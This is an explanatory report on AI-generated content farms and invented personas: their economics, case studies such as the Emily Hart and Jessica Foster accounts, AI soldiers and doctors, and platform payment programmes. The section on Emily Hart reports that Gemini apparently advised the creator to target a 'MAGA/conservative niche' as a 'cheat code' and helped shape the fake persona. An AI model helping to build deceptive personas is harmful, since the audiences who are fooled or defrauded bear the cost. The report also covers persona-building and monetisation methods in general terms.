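# Profit and politics in AI-generated content farms

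## What synthetic content farms are and where they came from

A content farm is a set of accounts or websites whose operators publish in bulk to gather an audience, which they use to make money or gain influence. In a synthetic content farm, generative AI produces the material. The operators usually hide who and where they are, and many post about the politics of a country they do not live in.

In 2026, some Facebook pages looked like small independent newsrooms in Seattle, New York and Washington. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), Meriem Mahdhi traced a network of at least 500 such pages towards Cambodia. Facebook disclosed administrators' locations for 119 of them, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Eight of the network's 39 websites had a public registration address, all in Cambodia's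 Siem Reap province. This evidence is good but partial, since Facebook gave no location for most of the pages. The operators mixed death hoaxes and celebrity gossip with posts hostile to Muslims and immigrants, and used them to send readers to the websites, which earn money through Google AdSense, a service that sells ad space for site owners.

### Personas, pay and counts

An AI persona is an invented person, or an AI copy of a real one, whom an operator presents as the author or speaker of posts. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documented 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts whose operators took the faces of real influencers, some of them Canadian, gave them AI voices, and altered their lip movements to match scripts about the US-Canada trade war. AI often wrote the scripts too.

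Content creators can pose as locals just by copying what locals post. Someone using the name Nieta Aqila told a Facebook group of more than 100,000 members, "I signed the Alberta independence petition". According to the extract in Pixel Envy's *Alberta Separatism and Monetized 'Content' on Social Media*, CBC reporters found that the person behind the account was an Indonesian noodle merchant and content creator, who in some cases had copied the posts of real Albertans.

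Operators can earn money from the platform itself or from advertising on their own sites. In a revenue-sharing programme, a platform pays account holders according to how their posts perform. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, described Meta's scheme as rewarding views and engagement even as AI-generated disinformation spreads. As an example of the advertising route, Downes (2026), quoting CBC, describes a Vietnamese company that mass-produced AI-generated content and posted it on its Facebook pages with a link to articles surrounded by ads for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and tourism in Nova Scotia.

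Views, followers and engagement are the usual measures of an audience. A platform counts a view when it registers that it showed a post or played a video, and each platform sets its own threshold. Followers are accounts that have subscribed to a page. Engagement is the number of reactions, comments and shares a post receives. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages largely to Vietnam. The median page had 11,000 followers. The operators had published 355,296 posts since 2025 and drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or roughly 270 per post.

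A content farm paid per thousand views can make enough money from many little-watched posts that it never needs a hit. At an illustrative rate of one dollar per thousand, a million views earn $1,000, whether they come from one video or from a thousand posts with a thousand views each. View counts don't show, however, whether viewers believed the posts.

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Influence operations are defined by their purpose and content farms by their method, so the same accounts can fit both definitions.

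### Before generative AI

People were making advertising money from political falsehoods before they had AI tools. In 2016 the reporters Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander found that teenagers and young men in Veles, a town in North Macedonia, were running more than a hundred websites about US politics and spreading false pro-Trump news for profit. They promoted their stories on Facebook and earned advertising money when Americans clicked through to the sites. Nearly ten years later, Silverman wrote in Indicator, a publication about online deception, that other people were running much the same business. His examples included Vietnam-linked Facebook pages that posted celebrity hoaxes and foreign-run YouTube channels that posted AI-generated videos about the trial of Sean Combs. In his view, X "supercharged" the activity when Elon Musk loosened moderation and began paying people for viral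 posts.

In an internal report from October 2019, which MIT Technology Review made public in 2021, Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found that networks of pages run largely from Kosovo and North Macedonia were reaching about 140 million people in the United States each month. About three quarters of those people followed none of the pages. Facebook's recommendation system had shown them the posts, so follower counts alone would have badly understated the audience.

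The older networks mostly reused other people's material. BuzzFeed News' *These "Canadian" Websites and Facebook Pages Are Actually Run From Overseas* describes pages whose memes and videos about Canadian identity and humour helped plagiarised or aggregated articles outrank the real Canadian outlets they came from. Because the articles were copied, operators did not need to be able to write like Canadians. One manager of a page called "Today's Canada" was a former football coach in California who also managed "Today's California".

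### What generative AI changed

By August 2024, content farms had begun to replace copied material with generated material. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-generated spam. The creators were learning how to make it from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. Such material is commonly called "AI slop", which DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) defines as mass-produced, low-effort and misleading AI-generated content that people often perceive as spam.

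The volume of posts since then is hard to imagine without AI. *Good Morning Vietspam* (Lead Stories, 2026) summarises a Belgian and Dutch investigation that found more than 750 Facebook pages aimed at Belgian and Dutch readers, with almost a million posts in two years, or roughly 1,300 a day. Many of the pages appear to belong to a Vietnamese company named BeeUp. Swedish investigators had already linked BeeUp to pages for Swedish readers in 2025, and fact-checkers have since found Vietnamese pages in Polish and others aimed at Australians and Canadians. It is difficult to see how a firm in Vietnam could have hired enough fluent Dutch and Swedish writers to produce so many posts.

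People who make or fight political content in Taiwan and India described the same change to Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) for *Generative Propaganda*. A consultant from northern India could now work in any part of the country, because staff used ChatGPT to translate local languages into rough English. In Taiwan, fact-checkers had long spotted outsiders by their mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan, and AI helps outsiders avoid those mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed suspicious accounts that argued in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in good English about the United States, faster than real Taiwanese users could have translated.

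Design skill also became less important. Taiwanese fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that content farms were expanding from text into video, which is harder to monitor because most video platforms have no reverse search. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes an industry that sells newcomers templates, AI voiceovers, account-creation services and the time of low-wage video editors, so they don't have to work out the tools themselves.

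AI has raised the output of each hour of labour in content farms, but they still need workers. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* describes Facebook pages that posted AI-generated pictures and life stories of Holocaust victims, including "Historical Snapshots", which claimed to be US-owned but was run from Myanmar. Each page published 10 to 50 posts a day, which the fact-checkers at Provereno judged to be a full-time job even with the writing and posting automated. In India, Daepp and colleagues found that operators still paid people to post and used AI to vary the wording so that neither fact-checkers nor algorithms would notice the repetition. Low wages therefore still matter. AFP's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) attributes Vietnam's long-standing click-farming trade to cheap labour and electricity.

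AI has not given content farm operators local knowledge, or even reliable spelling. The operators of a Sri Lankan network that posted anti-migrant material for British readers still wrote "fallow" for "follow", according to ISD's *Hate for Profit*.

### Motives and the labels that follow from them

Some operators care only about what a post earns. The Vietnamese network that Lavigne and colleagues studied appears to be a clear case, since its operators reused one story template for politicians of opposing parties. Other operators work for money but have a political client. Content farms can sell their audiences to anyone who wants a distribution channel, and political campaigns pay them for posts. One person told Daepp and colleagues that she had paid for comments in her favour and then found that the accounts posting them had earlier supported the party she opposed.

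Other operators do have a political aim and treat the income as a bonus or use it to keep going. Money and politics both shape their content, as they do for the farm with a client, and the term "mixed-motive operation" covers both cases. These categories form a scale, with state-driven operations, which a government directs or pays for, at the far end. An operator can move along the scale. A page that starts with sports gossip may add political content because it makes money, and later take on a client who wants to reach its audience.

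Accounts that use false identities, synchronised posting and inflammatory stories in bulk can look much the same from outside, whether their operators want profit, political influence or a mix of both. Platforms nevertheless sort them by purpose. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who is behind them, and in its threat reports it has tied the term to efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. A network that misleads people in the same way to collect ad money tends to count as spam.

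Platforms handle spam and influence operations differently for practical reasons. There is so much spam that platforms rely largely on automatic removal, whereas a suspected influence operation requires investigators and attribution, a judgement about who runs the operation and for whom, with a stated level of confidence. Operators seldom disclose their motives, so platforms have to infer them, often from limited evidence, and choose the label on that basis.

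An Australian case reported by AFP shows how differently the same operation can be labelled. AFP tracked more than a dozen Facebook pages, managed from Vietnam, with names such as "Swimming Secrets" and "Tennis Triumph". The pages began in mid-2025 as imitation fan accounts, and several later switched entirely to Australian politics, linking to AI-generated articles on sites full of ads. One widespread false claim was that Pauline Hanson, the leader of the right-wing party One Nation, had launched a US$12 million lawsuit against the governing Labor Party. Meta removed 13 pages in March 2026, citing violations of its rules, after AFP asked about them. A One Nation spokesperson called the pages "a clear case of foreign interference". The operators were foreign and in some sense interfering, but everything AFP described about the sites is consistent with a business seeking clicks.

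Researchers are divided over whether profit or politics drives videos about Alberta's possible secession from Canada. In 2025 DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, interpreted AI-generated videos on the subject as an attempt by makers of cheap content to exploit a rise in interest in separatism around the federal election. Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026), in *Slopaganda*, examined 20 YouTube channels with nearly 40 million total views, on which AI avatars and paid American actors posed as Albertans and often mispronounced or misunderstood what they were talking about. The researchers flagged the channels as a potential covert influence operation because nothing connected them to real people or organisations or to the secession movement. But they called the evidence on both origin and intent inconclusive, and Rusnell (2026), in *The Dishonest Online Campaign to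 Support Alberta Separatism*, reported a researcher's caution that the channels might be farming engagement for profit.

CBC's Eric Szeto told the broadcaster BTPM (2026) about tracking down presenters from channels of this kind. One said that "these guys from the Netherlands hired me" and handed over contacts and scripts. Another, a former professional golfer in Indiana who now works as a voice actor, told a very similar story and said he had not known he was part of a misinformation campaign. A Dutch employer with scripts and hired presenters sounds more like a small media business than a foreign ministry, although the hiring alone does not show who wanted those scripts.

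### The "Generative Propaganda" interviews

Daepp and colleagues studied these operations through interviews, while most of what researchers know about them comes from looking at accounts. They recorded 64 hours of interviews around the 2024 national elections in Taiwan and India, holding 55 interviews with 72 participants, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who make content, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers. They found participants through expert advice and then through the participants' own contacts, and one researcher coded all the transcripts for themes.

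The study compares five kinds of actor. Nation-states appeared only in the Taiwanese interviews, and political campaigns were more active in India. Troll groups are networks of mostly anonymous accounts that act together. Influencers post under a real name or a lasting pseudonym. Content farms build audiences to earn money from advertising or to sell other actors access to those audiences.

According to the study, these actors differ less in their technology than in what they stand to lose. Indian influencers and consultants worried about the law. One had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and the founder of an AI start-up put visible watermarks on synthetic videos after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress. They also worried about their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said the industry was so small that anyone caught doing something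 shady would not get work afterwards. Many creators therefore made their use of AI obvious, with cartoonish pictures that could persuade people without fooling them.

Faceless accounts carry much less of this risk. A farm's old posts can lower the price buyers will pay for its audience, but the operator can usually delete them before the sale, or rename the account and start again. Defamation and election laws do little to an operator in a country where the authorities have no interest in prosecuting. One small observation suggests how much traceability matters. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs' software after the company began charging a dollar a month, a trivial sum, but one that tied each user to an identity through the payment.

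The argument is persuasive, though the evidence for it is stronger on influencers than on farms. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and the creators they describe in India are consultants, influencers, technologists and advertisers, so most of what they report about farms comes from people who hired or fought them. BeeUp also complicates the argument slightly. Its chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, agreed to speak to the Belgian and Dutch journalists on camera, which someone who relied on anonymity would be unlikely to do. Being far from the courts in the audience's country may protect an operator as well as anonymity does.

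If low risk is common to both profit-driven and state-driven farms, there must be some other reason to tell them apart. The distinction would be useful if motive affected how many people a farm reaches, how easy it is to detect, or how its operators respond when a platform removes their accounts or cuts off their pay.

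## How AI personas borrow the trust given to soldiers, nurses, journalists and experts

Strangers have little reason to listen to an unknown account, so many operators give the account a trusted role, an occupation or status that audiences tend to believe, such as soldier, nurse, doctor or journalist. An operator with an image generator can create a picture of an invented nurse in a few minutes, without the years of work it takes a real nurse to earn that trust.

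### Building a persona: Emily Hart

Operators seldom explain how they work, but the creator of Emily Hart, an invented American nurse, has done so at length. He is a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who uses the name "Sam". He told his story to EJ Dickson of WIRED and then to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, for *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. Most of the figures for his costs and earnings come from him.

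Sam first tried to make an Indian woman persona for Indian men, but the pictures looked fake, and he found that Indian men spent little on this kind of content. He switched to Americans because they tip. His reason for then choosing conservatives is less clear. According to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), which summarises the WIRED report, Sam was getting nowhere with generic pictures of attractive women and asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for advice. Gemini recommended a "MAGA/conservative niche", after Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", and called it a "cheat code" on the grounds that conservative Americans, older men especially, often had more disposable income and were more loyal.

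Google disputes the suggestion that its chatbot, Gemini, steered Sam toward making Emily political. In The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer*, a spokesperson replied that Gemini "was asked how to reach an audience with specific political beliefs". KQED gives another account, in which Emily already existed as a generic all-American woman and her first few messages came from pro-Trump men in their sixties and seventies before Gemini advised making her political. If that order is right, the chatbot mostly confirmed what Sam could already see in his inbox.

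Sam next had to choose a role and a life for the persona. Gemini's advice had been that a pretty face wasn't enough and that followers would need a personality to connect with. The name Emily also came from Gemini. She became a blonde nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City, and in one video she had just come home from a 12-hour shift at Bellevue, a hospital there. As a medical student, Sam could presumably write about a nurse's day without much research. He added ice fishing, beer, a pickup truck, a rifle range and a red MAGA cap, which he knew about from following American politics and watching American television.

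A persona also needs a face that stays the same across posts. Sam used an image generator for this and, according to Dickson, gave an AI tool a picture of the actress Sydney Sweeney to work from. Video generators can add a voice and movement, but Sam found the results less convincing and mostly posted still pictures.

After that, Sam spent between half an hour and an hour a day making pictures and writing captions against immigration and abortion. He believed none of it, but noticed that more divisive captions drew more engagement. He used the Instagram profile to send followers to Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI-generated models, and also sold T-shirts mocking Democrats.

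By his account, Emily took three weeks to reach her first 1,000 followers and one more week to reach 14,000 or 15,000, with 20 million views. ThePrint says only that she had over 10,000 followers within a month. His income is less certain. ThePrint reports "a few thousand dollars a month", whereas KQED reports that he made a few thousand within days of opening the paid account. He created the Instagram account in January 2026 and Instagram removed it in February for "fraudulent" activity, so it could have sent him customers for two months at most. A Facebook account in Emily's name was still active when WIRED published its report on 21 April.

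Sam also created a liberal persona, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posted selfies with coffee in a fashionable part of Brooklyn. Commenters called her AI slop, and the persona failed. Sam concluded that Trump supporters were "super dumb". One attempt is weak evidence for this, particularly since Dickson thought the liberal character was much less developed than Emily. Sam had also put more time into Emily, and he was selling her to people who had already written to him.

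### Jessica Foster

Sam said he got the idea from a blonde "military girl" on Instagram who posted pictures of herself with Trump. The description fits Jessica Foster, an invented US Army soldier who by then had been posting for several weeks, but it also fits some of her imitators.

Reports disagree about when Foster appeared. *The most popular MAGA influencer you’ve never heard of* (Diaz, 2026) dates the launch of her Instagram profile to 14 December 2025. The Washington Post's report, also available in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, dates her first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November. The earlier date is more convincing because the newspaper describes the picture and caption of a specific post from that day. Diaz reported on 11 March that the account had a million followers, so it took at most about three and a half months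 to reach that number. The usual figure of four months comes from the Post's story, published on 20 March.

Foster's operator, who remains unknown, did this with only a little over 50 photos and videos. They showed her beside a fighter jet, walking with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran, and meeting Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelensky and Lionel Messi. Sam Gregory, who runs the video-advocacy group Witness, told the Post that AI tools now make it easier to keep a character consistent and to put her next to real public figures. He thought this closeness to power set her apart from the many other beautiful women online, real or not. It also let the operator post something new whenever there was news. After the Post asked for comment, the account posted a picture of Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz.

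The operator took much less care over the details. Foster's uniform combined the insignia of a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger school and a one-star general. She gave a speech to the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. Her name tape read "Jessica", although soldiers wear their surnames. An Army spokeswoman told the Post that officials could find no record of her.

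Foster posted pictures of her feet between the patriotic posts, and her profile linked to a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography. OnlyFans requires a verified adult behind every account, and it told Craig Silverman that this one had passed the check. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that when Silverman subscribed, he found pictures that appeared to show a real woman with her face hidden. So Foster may have been only partly synthetic, with an AI-generated face to attract followers on Instagram and pictures of an anonymous woman's body to sell on OnlyFans. OnlyFans later told the Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rules on verified human creators, which seems to conflict with its earlier answer. Foster's operator then moved her to Fanvue, where her profile listed her location as Fort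 Bragg, a large Army base in North Carolina.

The original Instagram account has since gone as well, and others have appeared in its place, according to NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier*. Silverman had already counted ten such accounts in March 2026, including Foster's, with nearly three million followers between them. Two of the others posed as policewomen, and none of the ten disclosed that the women were AI-generated. He sent the list to Meta, which said it would review the accounts, but all but one were still online when he published. Similar videos support the other side of a war. The Post, crediting the BBC, mentions hundreds of AI-generated videos of Iranian women soldiers and pilots cheering on Iran's military, although Iran bans women from combat roles.

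### Tearful soldiers and wounded veterans

Foster and Hart had names and biographies because their operators were selling a relationship, but most AI soldiers have neither. During the 2026 Iran war, Tuquero (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found at least 11 TikTok, Facebook and YouTube accounts that mainly posted AI-generated American service members, often in tears. Each account tended to reuse one background and one kind of script. The women spoke to their parents from snow or smoke, and the men spoke to their partners, often while holding a photograph. They then asked viewers for something, as when a soaked young woman standing in the ice said, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?"

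Together the 11 accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 24.9 million views. Average views ranged from 628 on one account to 465,127 on another. One of the most successful videos, in which a man wept for a dead comrade in front of a flag-draped coffin, had more than 764,000 views on TikTok alone. The operators took little care over the scripts, and in a video of 12 April one soldier announced that it was almost Christmas.

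It is less clear what the operators earned. Facebook said the pages that Tuquero flagged were not monetised, and many of the accounts sold nothing. One Facebook page, "Brave Marine", linked to a site with job listings for a maritime company, whose registered telephone number had appeared earlier in fraud campaigns. Some of the others may have been gathering followers for later use. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that this is a common pattern. All the accounts became unavailable after PolitiFact asked the platforms about them.

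*Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Facebook page called "America's Honor", which started posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by early October. In one video, a soldier at a lookout post tells viewers not to scroll, talks about how his mother would grieve if he died, and asks anyone who supports veterans to follow.

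Operators use veterans in much the same way, and don't need a war to do it. *Fake U.K. Veterans Fighting For Your Attention* (Malashenko, 2026) describes accounts on which different-looking men in British uniform recite exactly the same script. The operators had evidently decided that any man would do if he had the uniform and the flag. Some videos provoke anger on a veteran's behalf instead of asking for support directly. *AI Videos Of Disrespected Old Veterans Disrespect Reality* (Payne, 2026) examines videos of this kind, in which officials bully elderly veterans.

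These videos have become much harder to spot. Wilkins recalls an image from 2024 of a disabled veteran in a wheelchair with both prosthetic legs in one enormous boot. In November 2026, a video of a scarred veteran saluting at a Veterans Day parade was good enough that fact-checkers ran it through five detection tools. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (2026) lists its remaining flaws, including drumsticks that disappeared and medals that merged into the man's uniform.

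By September 2026, sellers were using AI-generated wounded veterans to sell merchandise. Clark (2026), in *New Chinese AI Scam Uses Fake Wounded Veterans to Sell Patriotic Merch*, covered the scam on the conservative American site RedState, and Johnson (2026), in *AI Scammers Exploit Veterans With Fake Military Images*, describes it in more detail. Men who had supposedly lost an eye or a nose in combat, or suffered terrible burns, offered handmade British flags for $200. Buyers received a printed Union Jack glued to plywood, in an envelope with Chinese writing on it. Similar AI veterans sold wreaths, bags and cutting boards.

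Johnson's account needs some caution because it appeared in a tabloid, and the same article confuses Emily Hart with the man who made her, describing her as a medical student who wanted to move to the United States. The envelope is reasonable evidence of where the flags came from, but weak evidence that the people who made the videos were Chinese, because a seller in any country can have a Chinese supplier post goods straight to the customer.

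### Journalists and news brands

Soldiers and veterans in these videos are usually invented, but operators often copy real journalists, whose faces viewers may already know from television. In August 2025, Indicator found 88 TikTok accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists to spread frightening falsehoods about kidnapped children.

Many operators pose as a news outlet rather than a person. Indicator later documented 101 TikTok accounts that posed as news organisations such as CNN and the Spanish-language broadcasters Telemundo and Televisa. Most had done little more than copy a logo and choose a vague handle such as "breaking_us", and only about a quarter had some version of the outlet's name in the handle. They still had 5.5 million followers. According to Indicator, an operator only has to make someone pause for about three seconds to get a view that might pay, and a familiar logo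 is enough for that. The Cambodian pages that looked like newsrooms in Seattle and New York relied on the same effect, but with invented brands.

Some of this material is political. Accounts posing as Telemundo had earlier falsely claimed that the United States had banned green card holders from leaving the country, a claim aimed at people with good reason to fear immigration policy. Fraudsters instead use journalists' faces to make money. In *We exposed a global AI scam*, an investigator from the British consumer group Which? saw 25 adverts in which celebrities and BBC journalists appeared to recommend an investment scheme. The adverts led to 24 websites, most of which imitated news organisations.

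### Doctors

Nearly all the doctor personas that investigators have exposed sell health advice or health products and have no visible connection to politics. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues*, by Jonathan Jarry, examines YouTube channels that give medical advice to older people. AI had produced the scripts, pictures and narration, and had made up the studies that the supposed doctor cited. Jarry wrote in English to one channel, whose doctor was a white English speaker, to ask for an interview. The reply, in Vietnamese, was "What can we help each other develop?", which reads like a message from someone looking for business partners. YouTube removed a channel called Senior Secrets in response to the research, according to TVO, the Ontario broadcaster that republished the article.

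The Taipei Times (2025) reported on a similar case in Taiwan. The YouTube channel of "Doctor Chen Chi-ming" offered health tips for middle-aged and elderly people and once had more than 23,000 subscribers. In one video he claimed that Taipei Veterans General Hospital had developed a bacterial therapy that could cure diabetes in three months. Taiwan FactCheck Center judged that he was probably AI-generated, and two Taipei hospitals confirmed that no such doctor worked for them.

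Other operators copy real doctors. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* explains that fraudsters train AI systems on public recordings of well-known physicians, then use the copies to endorse products. They have used the identity of Da-Wen Lu, a leading glaucoma specialist, since at least 2022, when it appeared in marketing for eye drops. The Center traces such products to China but describes the motive as commercial. Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026) reports that a doctor found an account selling hair products had taken dozens of her videos and used AI to give her an American accent.

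In an unusual case, Silverman, working with the German broadcaster NDR, found that a real German doctor had used a pseudonym to flood social media with AI-generated health material and sell books through it. The doctor had the qualification that other operators fake but still chose an invented identity. The doctor may have wanted to protect a reputation, which would fit what Daepp and colleagues heard in India about creators with something to lose.

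The production methods are close to those of the political farms, and at least one operator wrote from a country where many of those farms are based, but the audience is different. Older people with diabetes or failing eyesight will watch a long video for reasons unrelated to elections, so an operator who has found them has no obvious need for political content.

### Why a role works

A doctor or newsreader persona gives operators authority, because viewers are used to accepting what such people tell them about matters they can't judge for themselves. Few people would take a crying private's word on foreign policy, but they may feel sorry for her, and following her takes no effort. Soldiers also have a moral claim on viewers. Operators use it openly in videos that tell people to follow if they support the troops, which makes scrolling past feel a little like refusing that support.

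A role can also mark the persona as one of the audience's own. For Emily Hart, this sense of shared identity probably mattered more than her nursing did, since her captions were about immigration and abortion, and several admirers wrote to thank her for supporting Trump. Foster's military role also signalled shared identity, because the uniform appeals to many conservatives as a sign of shared loyalties. Military.com's *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise* suggests that pairing a political identity with a military or healthcare role speeds up engagement because viewers find both familiar.

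Few viewers can check such claims. The claim that Foster served in the Army was fairly easy to test, but a newspaper still had to ask an Army press office. Someone had to contact two hospitals about Doctor Chen. Hardly anyone will do that over a short video, and a soldier with no surname or unit can't be checked that way.

Real members of a profession know what it looks like, so a persona in uniform attracts some of the people best able to expose it. Veterans and commenters on conservative forums such as Free Republic caught the error on Foster's name tape, Diaz reports. Gregory Daddis, a historian who served in the US Army for 26 years, told Tuquero that the AI soldiers often had rank insignia in the wrong place and that their nearly perfect eyebrows seemed telling. Such scrutiny did little to stop Foster's growth, and it may help less in future. The administrators of Military Phony, a group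 that investigates false claims of military service, told Military.com that AI images can blur the details they rely on.

### Whether viewers know, and whether they mind

Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 comments in total. Some commenters said she was AI, many more seemed to think she was real, and one asked why she never replied. The comments are a poor sample of what viewers believed, because people who recognise a fake often scroll on and some of the admirers may be fake accounts.

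In the autumn of 2026, investor Olivia Moore of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $100 on AI tools to create an invented student for "RushTok", the TikTok craze around sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama. *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'* (Watson, 2026) reports that thousands of viewers couldn't tell the persona from a real student and that some didn't care. The stunt shows how little a passable persona costs. Like the comments on Foster's posts, it doesn't show how many people recognised the persona as AI, because Moore had no way to count those who saw through it and said nothing.

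AI labels don't seem to solve the problem. Some of the soldier videos that Tuquero examined were labelled as AI-generated, but people commenting on them still didn't appear to realise this. They may have missed the label or ignored it. Viewers who read the label and moved on wouldn't have left a comment, so the comments don't show how many people the labels help.

Alternatively, viewers may know and carry on anyway. Sam says he told paying subscribers that Emily was AI-generated and that they didn't seem to mind. Two or three had written to say they suspected it but would support her because she supported Trump. Dickson believes most of the men didn't care whether she was real and were paying for intimacy and for someone who agreed with them. Her explanation is plausible for subscribers, but they were a small and unusual part of the audience, and some of them kept asking Emily whether she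 was real. A diabetic watching Doctor Chen presumably cares very much whether the doctor is real, so the explanation would not easily apply there.

All this evidence comes from observations by journalists and operators, with no comparison group. To measure how much a uniform adds to belief, a researcher would have to show randomly chosen viewers the same face and script with and without it, then do the same with an AI label. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of Foster's success came from her Army role and how much from her looks, her politics or her pictures with Trump. The soldier videos are slightly better evidence for the effect of the role itself because they show little besides a uniform and tears, but their average views ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

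### Harm to the real professions

Thirteen American service members had died in the Iran war by 15 April 2026, and families of those still serving were seeing videos of invented soldiers saying goodbye. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, told Tuquero that the videos make people who already face a great deal of uncertainty more anxious. She also said the fakes make families less inclined to trust the verified information that military branches and support organisations send them on the same platforms.

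Service members are also targets of fraud. *That's not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) describes a campaign that was already warning troops and their families in September 2025, months before the Iran war, about criminals who fake faces and voices to cheat them. The sexualised personas do a different kind of damage. Kat Tenbarge, a journalist quoted by Diaz, said the Foster account objectified servicewomen while promoting the military.

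When operators copy doctors' faces, the doctors can lose control of what they appear to recommend, and their patients may follow the advice. A false cure for diabetes is dangerous if it persuades someone to stop taking medication. That harm is more direct than anything Foster's followers are likely to have suffered, though the doctor videos get less attention as a threat to public life.

Military Phony's administrators call the soldier personas "digital stolen valor". "Stolen valor" is the American term for claiming military service or honours that one did not earn. They describe the online version as using invented or exaggerated credentials to gain respect, sympathy or opportunities that belong to someone else. They accept that much of it falls outside the federal Stolen Valor Act, which covers false claims to particular honours, such as the Purple Heart, for tangible benefit. The comparison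 is not exact, since Foster's operator never claimed in person to have served, but the operator did use a uniform to collect money and attention, which is what real veterans object to. When Military.com asked the Pentagon about the trend, an official declined to comment on it directly, said that impersonating a member of the armed forces was a federal crime, and referred the reporters to the FBI, which had not replied by publication.

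## How the money is made

An operator with 100,000 followers for an invented soldier still needs a way to make money from them. Social media platforms are the most obvious source. Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all run revenue-sharing programmes, whose rules determine what a farm has to make and how big it has to grow before it earns anything from them. Operators can also take money from viewers, advertisers on their own websites, account buyers, and beginners who want to learn the trade.

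### Facebook Content Monetization

Meta launched its current programme in October 2024 by inviting one million creators who were already earning on Facebook, according to Meta's *Monetize More Content with Facebook’s New Streamlined Program* (2024). The programme pays for photos, text posts and stories as well as short videos (Reels). This suits content farms, since a captioned picture costs almost nothing to make with AI.

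Meta's *Facebook Content Monetization* describes the programme as invitation-only, which it still was in 2026, though creators can fill in a form to express interest. Meta has since added another way in, Creator Fast Track, for people who have built an audience elsewhere. According to Tubefilter's *Hey creators, Meta really wants to pay you $3,000 to start posting*, they receive $1,000 a month for three months if they have at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and $3,000 a month if they have more than a million. They must post at least 15 Reels every 30 days, but can reuse their own videos from other platforms. They stay in the main programme after the bonus ends.

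Facebook has paid creators in both rich and poor countries, including the makers of AI spam whom 404 Media found in India, Vietnam and the Philippines.

Meta bars creators from earning money from misinformation or misleading medical information and restricts earnings from strong language and debated social issues, according to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*. As written, these rules exclude much of what political farms post, but Australia's ABC News Verify found Meta paying pages that appeared to break them.

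Meta used to have a more concrete test for misinformation. It refused to pay for posts that its outside fact-checkers had rated false. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content* (Silverman, 2025) pointed out that this would leave the rule without effect there, even if Meta never repealed it, because nobody would produce the ratings that triggered it. The general ban on earning from misinformation remained, but Meta now needed another way to identify misinformation. It replaced the fact-checkers with a system in which users add notes to misleading posts, and a spokesperson did not clarify whether a post with such a note could still earn money.

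At least one page, "NO Filter Seeking Truth", had been unable to earn money under the old rule. Its manager told Silverman that Meta had penalised it too often for false information, and she called the end of fact-checking "great information". The page had spread a false claim that US immigration authorities were paying people $750 for each undocumented immigrant they reported.

The rule had never mattered much for other farms. Silverman noted that fact-checkers seldom rated AI-generated pictures of starving people because the pictures contained no claim to check. The same is true of posts in which a weeping soldier asks for a follow. The change therefore mainly helps operators who write hoax headlines.

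### TikTok Creator Rewards

TikTok publishes clearer entry conditions in *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024). Creators must be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the last 30 days and a personal account in good standing. The program pays only for original videos longer than a minute. The amount depends on originality, how long people watch, engagement and how well the video matches popular searches. There is an extra reward linked to how much advertising the account's audience watches.

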